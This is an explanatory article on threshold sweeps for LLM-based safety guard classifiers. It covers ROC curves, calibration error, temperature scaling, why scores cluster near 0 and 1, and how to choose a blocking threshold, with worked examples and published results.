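# Threshold sweeps on safety classifiers with binary or clustered scores

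## What is a threshold sweep and what can it show?

A guard model is a classifier, usually a language model, that labels messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe so that the application can block the unsafe ones. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, where the input is only the user's message, from response classification, where the input also includes the chatbot's answer. Most guards then name a category of harm, but the decision to block needs only the initial safe or unsafe label.

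A safety classifier's yes or no usually comes from a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the item is more likely to be unsafe. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the application flags every item that scores at or above it and lets the rest through. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.51 and another 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the second.

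A threshold sweep repeats this last step at a series of thresholds and records the decisions and error rates at each. The guard runs only once per item because its scores don't depend on the threshold, so a sweep over a hundred thresholds takes almost no extra compute.

### Two ways to be wrong

A guard makes a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags something harmless, and a false negative, or miss, when it lets something harmful through. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran a range of models as content moderators on the same set of about 1,400 items. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both raised a false alarm on a sentence whose writer calls coming out to their parents hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B missed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is plainly hostile but contains no slur.

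Two rates measure these errors. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard flags. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe items that it flags. Each threshold produces one pair of rates, called the guard's operating point.

Recall and the false positive rate are each close to useless without the other. A program that flags everything has perfect recall. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B caught 92% of harmful items but also flagged 85% of benign ones.

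### A sweep by hand

Take ten prompts, five of them unsafe and five safe, and suppose that a guard gives them these scores:

- Unsafe: 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.55, 0.35
- Safe: 0.62, 0.41, 0.28, 0.15, 0.06

The guard is decent but imperfect. One safe prompt (0.62) scores higher than two of the unsafe ones, and one unsafe prompt (0.35) scores within the range of the safe ones. The sweep counts the scores at or above each of three thresholds.

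| Threshold | Unsafe prompts flagged (recall) | Safe prompts flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.7 | 2/5 | 0/5 |

Raising the threshold can only remove prompts from the flagged set, so the true positive and false positive rates either fall or stay the same. At 0.3, the classifier flags all five unsafe prompts and two safe ones. At 0.7, it flags no safe prompts but misses three of the five unsafe ones.

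We can plot each row of the table as a point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. The points for every possible threshold trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. We can draw the curve more quickly without using thresholds. We sort the ten prompts from the highest score to the lowest and start at the bottom left corner of the plot. Going down the list, we move up by a fifth for each unsafe prompt and right by a fifth for each safe one. Here the curve goes up three steps, right one, up one, right one, up one, and then right three to the top right corner. The three rows of the table are three of the points along the way.

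The area under this curve is a common summary of a guard's performance. For the ten prompts it is 0.88, which means the unsafe prompt has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt.

The curve moves in steps. With ten prompts there are at most eleven operating points, because every threshold between two neighbouring scores gives the same one. No threshold can produce the values on a straight line drawn between two neighbouring points. Halfway between the points for 0.3 and 0.5, for example, recall would be 0.9, which would mean catching four and a half prompts out of five. Some published results make the mistake of using such values. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examined DonkeyRail, a classifier that flags an AI agent's replies when they overlap too heavily with the records the agent retrieved. The operating points for all 21 of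 its published configurations were interpolated from the ROC curve. When Xiao applied the thresholds directly and counted, the false-positive rate changed in 19 configurations, and at least one of the true-positive and false-positive rates changed in all 21.

### Choosing a cut-off and checking one

People run threshold sweeps for two reasons. One is to choose an operating point. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter in front of a small language model. The filter, Jev, is a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies. They tested the system on 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. With Jev's threshold at 0.50, the system answered 17 of the harmful prompts (2.4%) and turned away 27 of the safe ones (10.8%). At 0.765, it turned away only 4.0% of the safe prompts but answered 4.6% of the harmful ones. The sweep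 shows both error rates at each threshold, and the better choice depends on how serious each kind of error is.

The other reason to run a sweep is to check whether a finding depends on the threshold. Suppose someone reports that a guard catches nearly all harmful requests at a threshold of 0.5. People often choose 0.5 only because it is the middle of the scale, so the evaluator can recompute the result at 0.4 or 0.8 to see whether it still holds. On the ten prompts, the claim that the guard catches at least four in five unsafe prompts holds at 0.3 and 0.5 but fails at 0.7, so anyone who makes that claim should also state the threshold. The weaker claim that the guard flags a larger share of the unsafe prompts than of the safe ones holds at all three thresholds.

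How well a finding holds when the threshold changes depends as much on the test prompts as on the guard. The harmful prompts in the Jev experiment came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and safe ones designed to trigger overcautious filters. Cognetti and Krishnamachari report enough counts to compare Jev's own blocking decisions at two thresholds, excluding cases where the language model behind it refused on its own.

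| Threshold | AdvBench (harmful) blocked | XSTest unsafe blocked | XSTest safe blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 517/520 (99.4%) | 181/200 (90.5%) | 24/250 (9.6%) |
| 0.90 | 510/520 (98.1%) | 151/200 (75.5%) | 1/250 (0.4%) |

Changing the threshold hardly affects recall on AdvBench, but the same change lowers recall by 15 percentage points on XSTest. This is because Jev's average score was 0.98 on AdvBench, far above either cut-off, but 0.87 on the unsafe half of XSTest, where many more prompts score between the two cut-offs. An evaluator who had only AdvBench would have called the filter robust to the choice of threshold, a conclusion Cognetti and Krishnamachari warn against.

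A full curve can serve both purposes. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) presents a guardrail with two scores, each with its own threshold. For each score, it plots recall against precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe. Every point on these curves is one threshold, so the paper treats the curves as a sensitivity analysis and also uses them to pick the operating point. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, one score did best with a threshold near 0.25 and the other near 0.40, so 0.5 was not the best choice for either.

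### Calibration and ranking

Two properties of scores are easy to run together, and a good deal of confusion about sweeps comes from doing so.

A ranking is the order of the items by score. The staircase construction used only this order, so the order determines every operating point a guard can reach, and no threshold can correct a bad order. For example, Jev gave 0.88 to a safe question about how best to choke an opponent in judo and 0.47 to an unsafe question about how to snipe a local politician. Any threshold low enough to block the unsafe question also blocks the safe one.

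A guard is well calibrated if its scores match how often items are actually unsafe. For example, 80% of the items it scores 0.8 should be unsafe. Calibration depends on the values of the scores, so a guard that gave those same items 0.6 would be poorly calibrated.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It works with confidence, the probability that the guard assigns to its own verdict. A score of 0.92 is an "unsafe" verdict with confidence 0.92, and a score of 0.06 is a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.94, so for a yes-or-no decision confidence never drops below 0.5. The evaluator sorts the items into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

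ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of items in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of items in that bin, and N is the total number of items. Two bins are enough to illustrate this with the ten prompts.

- Confidence from 0.5 to 0.75 covers six prompts, those with scores 0.66, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.35 and 0.28. Their average confidence is 0.632. Four of the six verdicts are right, an accuracy of 0.667, so the gap is 0.035.
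- Confidence above 0.75 covers the other four, with scores 0.92, 0.81, 0.15 and 0.06. Their average confidence is 0.88 and all four verdicts are right, so the gap is 0.12.

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.035 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.069, or 6.9%. With only ten prompts, that figure is mostly noise, but the calculation is the same for ten thousand. Liu and colleagues measured nine guard models from 2023–24 and found that the lowest average ECE was 11.4%. An ECE above 10% is usually considered poor.

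Halving all ten scores worsens calibration without changing the ranking. The ROC curve stays the same, and every operating point is still available at half its old threshold. But the highest score is now 0.46, so a guard with its threshold at 0.5 flags nothing, and the ECE on the same two bins rises from 0.069 to 0.26. A guard that gives all ten prompts a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are unsafe, but it doesn't rank them.

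This happens with real models. Of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but it missed 54% of harmful items, and its confidence was second-worst at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. (The ROC curve depends on a slightly different ranking, of unsafe items against safe ones, but the same point applies.) If a human reviewer took over the half of the items on which each model was least confident, OLMo would be wrong on 24.7% of the rest, while Gemma-2-9B, which had a higher ECE of 0.168, would be wrong on 8.4%.

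### Log-odds

Scores near the ends of the scale are hard to compare by eye. A score of 0.99 looks almost the same as one of 0.999, though the first implies one chance in a hundred that the item is safe and the second one in a thousand. Converting the scores to log-odds spreads them out. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Scores below 0.5 become negative, with 0.1 as far below zero (−2.2) as 0.9 is above it. On this scale the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.91.

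Temperature scaling, a standard repair for calibration, also works on log-odds. It divides every item's log-odds by one fitted number, the temperature. Because the temperature is positive, this keeps the items in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Hu fitted a temperature to each of six general-purpose models, with values from 2.7 to 9.0, and cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or the order of the items by confidence. The verdicts stayed the same because their cut-off was 0.5, but scaling can change which items a different threshold catches. With a temperature of 3, for example, a score of 0.95 falls to 0.73, which is no longer above a threshold of 0.9.

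### A table of identical rows

Google says that different thresholds "usually" give different counts of errors, but sometimes they don't. An evaluator may run a guard at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and get exactly the same recall and false-positive rate at all three.

If no item's decision changes anywhere in the range, the sweep is flat, but identical figures alone don't show that no decision changed. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) describes a system in which a threshold decides which cases go on to a second, expert model. Two of its accuracy figures stay at 0.868 and 0.828 at all six thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8, because neither calculation depends on which cases go to the second model. Decisions still changed within that range, as recall on damaged crops fell from 0.974 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.929 at 0.6.

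If a sweep really is flat, the arbitrary choice of cut-off made no difference, which seems like good news to someone checking a finding but a problem to someone who wants to use the threshold to choose an operating point. The ranking of the scores alone determines which operating points exist, and calibration is a separate property, but many evaluators would still take a flat sweep as a sign that the guard's scores are badly calibrated.

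## How do safety classifiers produce scores, and why do the scores bunch together?

A sweep is flat when few or no items score between the thresholds, which depends partly on how the scores were produced. Language models write words rather than numbers, so a score has to be derived from something else. Nearly all of the half a dozen common methods can leave almost no scores in the middle of the scale, where people usually put their thresholds, but for different reasons.

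### The probability of a label

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means the token is more likely. Meta trained its Llama Guard models to begin their answer with "safe" or "unsafe", so the logits of those two labels at the first step show how close the decision was.

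Liu and colleagues took the scores of all nine guards in their study from the logits of the label tokens. They set aside every other token and rescaled the two labels' probabilities to add up to 1. For the "unsafe" label this gives:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(unsafe) − z(safe))))

Here z is a label's logit. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, which equals the score's log-odds. A gap of 5 gives a score of 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

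*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses the same formula for the guard model in its moderation platform. Administrators can set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 1, with presets at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and Wang and Li describe the result as a smooth trade-off between false alarms and misses. How smooth it is depends on how the gaps are distributed. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 correspond to log-odds of −0.85 and 0.85, so moving from the lowest preset to the highest changes the decision only for items whose gaps fall in that 1.7-wide window. If a guard's gaps were spread evenly from −10 to 10, about 8.5% of items would fall there. A guard that separates safe from unsafe items well would have fewer, because it pushes the two groups towards opposite ends.

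*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which fine-tunes Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts, uses a slightly different formula. If the first token the guard writes is "unsafe", the score is that token's probability, and if it is "safe", the score is 1 minus that probability. The formula doesn't rescale, so when the verdict is "safe", any probability the model gives to other words counts towards "unsafe". For example, if a guard gives 0.90 to "safe", 0.06 to "unsafe" and 0.04 to everything else, the TWGuard score is 0.10 and the rescaled score is 0.0625. The difference should be tiny for a guard that nearly always writes one of its two labels, but an evaluator who reuses a threshold from elsewhere should still check which formula it belongs to.

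The 0-to-1 scale can hide large shifts in log-odds, as a small test by Liu and colleagues shows. They gave each guard an input containing only a space, then one containing only the word "unsafe". The probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2% for the original Llama Guard, and from 99.5% to 92.0% for WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI. In log-odds, the shifts were similar, about 2.6 for Llama Guard and 2.9 for WildGuard. WildGuard's probability changed less because it started closer to 100%, where the same shift in log-odds produces a smaller change in probability.

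### Why training widens the gap

Developers usually train a guard on examples with hard labels, each marked either safe or unsafe. The usual loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For an unsafe example with gap g, this loss is ln(1 + exp(−g)).

The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.0067 at 5, and 0.000045 at 10. It keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap is 1 − p, the probability still left on the wrong label, so the gradient shrinks as the gap grows but doesn't vanish.

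If a guard already classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its gaps would lower the loss on every example without changing any verdict or the ranking. Training can therefore keep making the scores more extreme after the ranking has stopped improving.

Disagreement in the labels can keep a guard's scores away from 0 and 1. Suppose the guard can't tell ten examples apart, and eight are labelled unsafe and two safe. The total loss is lowest when the guard gives all ten a score of 0.8, which is a logit gap of about 1.4. A wider gap would lower the loss a little on the eight unsafe examples but raise it more on the two safe ones. This only works if the guard can't tell the examples apart, and a model with billions of parameters can often use some detail of wording to fit each label separately.

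Cleaning the training data also weakens the restraint on extreme scores. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes splitting the training data in two and using models trained on one part to correct the labels in the other. Accuracy mostly improved, which the report attributes to removing noisy labels and so making the categories easier to separate. By the arithmetic above, the cleaning should also have removed some of the disagreement that keeps scores moderate.

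In practice the gap stays finite because training stops. Chu and colleagues, for example, trained TWGuard for about one pass over 16,267 prompts. Hu's fitted temperatures for general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and each temperature is the factor by which the gaps were too wide.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that guards become overconfident because training concentrates on a single verdict token, which rewards a guard for relying on a few telling words. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides 15% of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. It repeats this with three random choices of hidden words. The difference between the two log-likelihoods replaces the logit gap, and the same S-shaped formula turns it into a score.

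Lek and colleagues revealed the XSTest prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recomputed the score at each step. Ordinary guards' scores often jumped from low to near-certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared. Some of that jump comes from the formula that converts the gap into a score. If the gap rose steadily through −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the score would go 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98, which looks abrupt even though the evidence arrives at a constant rate. The formula can't explain the whole jump, though, because LLaDA-Guard uses the same one and its scores climbed more smoothly.

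Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guards, and LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. It's unclear whether the new scoring method is the reason. They ran the same weights as an ordinary verdict-token guard, which is the right comparison, but they report only ranking and accuracy for that version, not calibration. LLaDA-Guard's training also combines the usual loss on hard labels with a term that rewards it for reconstructing the text.

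### Rounding

Different scores can become identical when a computer stores them. Many people run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, its values are 1/256 apart, so the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. Any score above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1.

| Format | Step just below 1 | Rounds to 1 above about | Logit gap at that point |
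|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.998 | 6.2 |
| float16 | 0.00049 | 0.9998 | 8.3 |
| float32 | 0.00000006 | 0.99999997 | 17.3 |

Two prompts with gaps of 7 and 12 are far apart in log-odds, but in bfloat16 both score exactly 1. Items with the same score are tied, and no threshold can separate them.

The same thing doesn't happen near 0, because floating-point formats have much finer steps between small numbers. Gaps of −7 and −12 give 0.0009 and 0.000006, and bfloat16 can store both. So a guard with equally wide gaps on both sides would show many exact ties at the top and distinct tiny scores at the bottom. An evaluator who saved the probabilities of "safe" can still rank the top items, because gaps of 7 and 12 give "safe" probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.000006.

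The TWGuard recipe can make scores bunch at the bottom of the range instead. A safe prompt with a gap of −7 has a 0.999 probability of "safe". If the program stores that probability in bfloat16, it rounds to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of exactly 0. Chu and colleagues start from the logarithm of the probability, here −0.0009, which bfloat16 can hold. This keeps the score above 0 as long as the program switches to a more precise format before converting the logarithm back to a probability.

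Rounding can also happen a step earlier, in the logits. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 values are 1/8 apart. If both labels' logits are in that range, the difference between them is a multiple of 1/8, and the possible scores near 0.5 are 0.469, 0.500, 0.531 and so on. A spreadsheet with two decimal places also shows everything from 0.995 up as 1.00 and everything below 0.005 as 0.00, whatever format the guard ran in.

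### Reasoning before the verdict

Some newer guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, write out their reasoning before they give a label. An evaluator can still read the probability of the label token, but it now measures how well the label agrees with the reasoning before it. That reasoning usually states the conclusion already ("this request asks for instructions that could hurt someone, so it violates the policy"). *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1.

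The guard may still have been unsure, but the uncertainty went into which argument it wrote. Suppose that a borderline prompt leads the guard to an "unsafe" conclusion in 70% of runs and a "safe" one in the other 30%. Each run gives a label probability close to 1 or close to 0. To find the 0.7, we'd have to average over many runs:

P(unsafe) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(unsafe | reasoning)

The sum is over all the arguments the guard might write. A single run samples only one of them, so the score for a difficult prompt can be at one extreme in one run and at the opposite extreme in the next.

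### Confidence in words or on a scale

An evaluator who can see only a model's text can ask the model for a numeric rating. A whole-number rating from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, so a sweep can reach at most eleven operating points, counting the one where the guard flags nothing. If the ratings are divided by 10, thresholds of 0.61, 0.65 and 0.69 all give the same result as 0.7. The sweep reaches even fewer points if the model uses only a few of the ten numbers. Verbal answers have the same limitation. A program that converts "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "certain" into 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 produces only four scores, and the distances between them are arbitrary.

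The method used to convert a 1-to-10 rating into a score between 0 and 1 can change whether content is flagged. Dividing a rating of 5 by 10 gives 0.5, which meets a threshold of 0.5. Rescaling so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1 gives 0.44 for the same rating, which falls below the threshold.

What a score means also depends on the wording of the question. A model that answers "safe, confidence 9 out of 10" has given its confidence in a "safe" verdict, so the score for "unsafe" should be near 0.1. Sweeping a threshold over the raw confidence would flag the prompts that the model rates safe with the most confidence. If the question asks how severe the harm would be, a 3 out of 10 doesn't mean a 30% chance that the prompt is unsafe, because a prompt can be a certain but mild violation of the rules.

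### Votes

Another way to get a number from text is to run the guard k times and take the share of runs that output "unsafe". This gives k + 1 possible scores. With five runs, they are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

For a guard that gives its label immediately, voting is a noisy and compute-heavy way to estimate the label probability. If the probability of "unsafe" is 0.99, five runs all say "unsafe" 95% of the time, so the vote shares cluster near 0 and 1, as the probabilities do. If the program always picks the most likely token, all k runs are normally identical, and the score gives no more information than a single hard label.

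Voting makes more sense for a reasoning guard, because its reasoning can differ from run to run. With only a few runs, though, the score is imprecise. The borderline prompt above, with its 70% chance of an "unsafe" conclusion, would score 1 in 17% of five-run votes, 0.8 in 36%, 0.6 in 31% and 0.4 or lower in the remaining 16%. At a threshold of 0.7, the prompt would be flagged in about 53% of votes, and repeating the whole sweep would give slightly different results each time.

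To prepare training data, the Qwen Team used a vote to find the token at which a chatbot's answer becomes unsafe. They cut each answer off after every token in turn, had several language models write continuations, and ran the same guard on each completed answer, counting each result as a vote. If at least 85% of the votes were unsafe or controversial, they marked the token as a candidate. They chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotators in pilot experiments. With ten continuations, though, cut-offs of 81%, 85% and 90% all require nine votes.

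A vote like this also depends on how prone the models writing the continuations are to produce harmful text. The Qwen Team notes that even a harmless opening can get a high share of unsafe continuations for this reason. They therefore added a second check, in which a larger model judges only the words written so far, and counted a token as unsafe only if both methods flagged it.

### Severity levels and bare labels

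Qwen3Guard's main version labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. To create the controversial label, the Qwen Team trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and applied the label when a pair disagreed about an item. The user picks a strict mode, which blocks controversial items, or a loose mode, which allows them, so the classifier in effect has a threshold with two useful settings.

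The choice between strict and loose mode can matter a great deal. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a test set with a stricter definition of unsafe content, it had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the Taiwanese prompts of Chu and colleagues, strict mode gave a better F1 but tripled the false-positive rate.

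Wang and Li claim that Qwen3Guard can offer only these two modes. Its answer begins with "Safety:" and the label comes afterwards, so the first token's logits don't contain the verdict. Wang and Li conclude that nobody can tune a threshold on it. They did not test this claim, and they are promoting a competing system.

Qwen3Guard's label comes a few tokens after the first one, always in the same position. Because a language model computes logits at every step and Qwen3Guard's weights are public, anyone who runs the model can read the probabilities of the three labels at that position. Adding the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial" gives a score for strict mode. The streaming version, which checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, has a separate output layer that produces a probability for each severity level directly.

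Other researchers have used graded scores from the main version of Qwen3Guard. Lek and colleagues measured how well thirteen guards rank items across all thresholds, and the largest Qwen3Guard model came first. They also tested guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged five of these prompts, with an average confidence of about 78%, so a higher threshold would have let at least some of them through.

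Wang and Li also make the argument with calculus, writing that the derivative of the decision with respect to the logits is non-zero for OpenGuardrails and undefined for Qwen3Guard. But any decision that flips at a threshold, including OpenGuardrails's, is a step function, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the step. Their claim about Qwen3Guard does hold for someone who uses it through a service that returns only the text.

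Wang and Li list OpenAI's moderation service as having no adjustable threshold, and say that users have to approximate one by processing the output themselves. They can do this because the service returns scores. Chu and colleagues used scores from OpenAI's service and from Perspective, a toxicity-rating service, to narrow 21,012 chatbot prompts to 930 for human annotators. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because the services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. This prevents a straightforward calibration test, but a threshold sweep is still possible.

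If a service returns only "safe" or "unsafe", there are no graded scores to sweep. An evaluator can code the labels as 0 and 1, but every threshold above 0 and up to 1 will give the same decisions.

The table counts the operating points that a sweep from 0.3 to 0.7 could reach at most with each type of score.

| Type of score | Operating points from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Label probability from float32 logits | no practical limit |
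| Label probability from bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32 | 14 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, divided by 10 | 5 |
| Share of ten votes | 5 |
| Share of five votes | 3 |
| Three severity levels, coded 0, 0.5 and 1 | 2 |
| Hard label, coded 0 and 1 | 1 |

The actual number of operating points can be much lower, because each one requires at least one item with that score. A label probability can take millions of values in this range, but a test set may have no items that score there.

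### What measurements of real guards show

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of how reliable guards' confidence is. They tested nine guards on four sets of chatbot responses and six of those guards on seven sets of prompts. They used a twelfth set for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model out of its safety training. On the prompts of WildGuardMix, a mixed set of safe and unsafe requests, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Most items therefore scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, so sweeping the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would not change their verdicts.

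The average ECE ranged from 11.4%, for MD-Judge on responses, to 28.5%, for Llama-Guard on prompts. The averages conceal large differences between test sets.

| Guard | XSTest | OpenAI Moderation | HarmBench prompts | Average of seven prompt sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 20.5% | 9.0% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 8.8% | 16.1% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 18.6% | 15.7% | 59.4% | 22.0% |
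| WildGuard | 5.0% | 33.8% | 6.3% | 14.4% |

All 239 HarmBench prompts are unsafe, so Llama-Guard's ECE of 68.1% means it classified many of them as safe with high confidence. WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on XSTest and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. If a guard is nearly always confident, its ECE is low on datasets where it is nearly always right and rises when the annotators' definition of "unsafe" differs from the one it applies.

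A guard can also be poorly calibrated without having crowded scores. Liu and colleagues found that three of the nine guards weren't overconfident: MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards from NVIDIA. MD-Judge had the best average ECE on responses. But Aegis-Guard-Defensive, despite its less extreme scores, had an average ECE of 22.7% on prompts and 26.1% on responses, among the worst results in the study.

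A guard's calibration also varied with which chatbot wrote the answers it was judging. On answers to jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for an early Qwen model's answers and 37.3% for Koala's. Each figure is based on only about 60 answers sorted into 15 bins, so the exact values are imprecise.

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated than older ones. In the 2026 comparison by Lek and colleagues, the average ECE over seven test sets was 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 12.7% for Llama Guard 4, compared with 10.9% for WildGuard and 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, which are both older. Small differences between papers mean little, since Llama Guard 3's ECE on XSTest was 13.9% in the first audit and 7.7% in the second.

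Llama Guard 4 also stands out on negative log-likelihood, as reported by Lek and colleagues. This is the training loss from earlier, applied to test items, and for a confident mistake it roughly equals the logit gap. Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.69 per item, while no other guard exceeded 0.65. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the true label, was 0.127. If nearly all its scores were at 0 or 1, a rough estimate is that 13% of its verdicts were wrong, with an average gap of around 13 on those mistakes. An ordinary sweep would never reach such mistakes, because a gap of 13 corresponds to a score of 0.999998.

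Changing the threshold can easily correct other mistakes. On NotInject, IBM's Granite Guardian raised 20 false alarms, and their average confidence was between 61% and 71%, depending on how many trigger words the prompts contained.

Some recent guards are well calibrated by their developers' own measurements. *SafeLens* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.4% for the fast classifier that handles easy cases in its video guard, and the label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had an ECE of 4.3%. The SafeLens figure comes from the validation set used to choose the classifier's threshold. Even so, both figures are evidence that training does not always produce an overconfident guard, though it often does.

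## How is a blocking threshold chosen?

Two developers running the same guard on the same traffic can have good reasons to block different messages, because a missed unsafe message may do much more harm in one product than in the other. Developers commonly keep the default threshold of 0.5, calculate one from the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, choose the one that maximises F1, or cap the false-positive rate. Which method makes sense depends on whether the scores are calibrated or only well ranked.

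### The default of 0.5

Many developers never choose a threshold. If a guard always writes the more likely of its two labels and an application uses that label directly, the application blocks a prompt whenever "unsafe" is more likely than "safe". This is the same as a threshold of 0.5 on the rescaled label probability.

If scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors. Six in ten items that score 0.6 are unsafe, so flagging them is wrong less often than letting them through. But counting errors this way treats blocking a recipe as equally bad as answering a bomb-making request.

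A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning if the scores aren't calibrated. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven vision-language models to label inputs U for unsafe or S for safe. They worded the instruction in 15 ways and took the scores from the logits of the two labels. Under two of the wordings, Gemma-3-12B ranked 8,109 images almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.751 and 0.749. But at a threshold of 0.5, it misclassified 29.5% of the images with one wording and 37.1% with the other. Equal areas don't guarantee equal error rates at the best threshold, but much of the difference probably comes from where 0.5 falls among the scores. An evaluator who compares wordings only at 0.5 could reject one that just needed a different threshold.

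### Weighing the two errors

Suppose an item has probability p of being unsafe. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to pick the class with the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging is at least as cheap as allowing when p reaches this threshold:

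t* = C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. The online textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* works through a case in which a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, which gives 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

Nobody knows exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but a rough ratio may be enough. If a miss is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between 0.17 and 0.05, and the exact ratio matters only for items that score in that range. The ratio can also differ by type of harm, and a guard that scores each category separately can then have a separate threshold for each.

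The formula works only if p is a real probability. An overconfident guard might have log-odds that are three times too large, which temperature scaling with a temperature of 3 would correct. A prompt that this guard scores 0.02 really has about a 21% chance of being unsafe. If missing an unsafe prompt is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, the application should block that prompt, but a threshold of 0.1 on the raw scores lets it through. The correct raw threshold is about 0.0014, or about 0.000000003 with a temperature of 9, the highest that Hu fitted. This kind of overconfidence makes no difference only when the two errors are equally bad, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

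Scores can also stop being calibrated when the traffic changes. The formula has no term for how common unsafe items are, because a calibrated probability already takes that into account. Suppose a developer calibrates a guard on a test set that is half unsafe, then deploys it where 1% of prompts are unsafe. On the test set, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 that a prompt was unsafe. In deployment the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, so the application should now allow that prompt. A developer who doesn't correct the scores would have to raise the threshold to 0.917 instead. This assumes that the unsafe prompts in deployment resemble those in the test set, and that the safe ones do too.

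A developer with uncalibrated scores can still choose a threshold by weighing misses against false alarms. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts both kinds of error on labelled data, multiplies each count by a weight for how bad that error is, and adds the results. The developer then picks the threshold with the lowest total. scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, has a tool called TunedThresholdClassifierCV that can do this. The labelled data must contain the same share of unsafe items as the real traffic, or the developer must reweight the counts to match.

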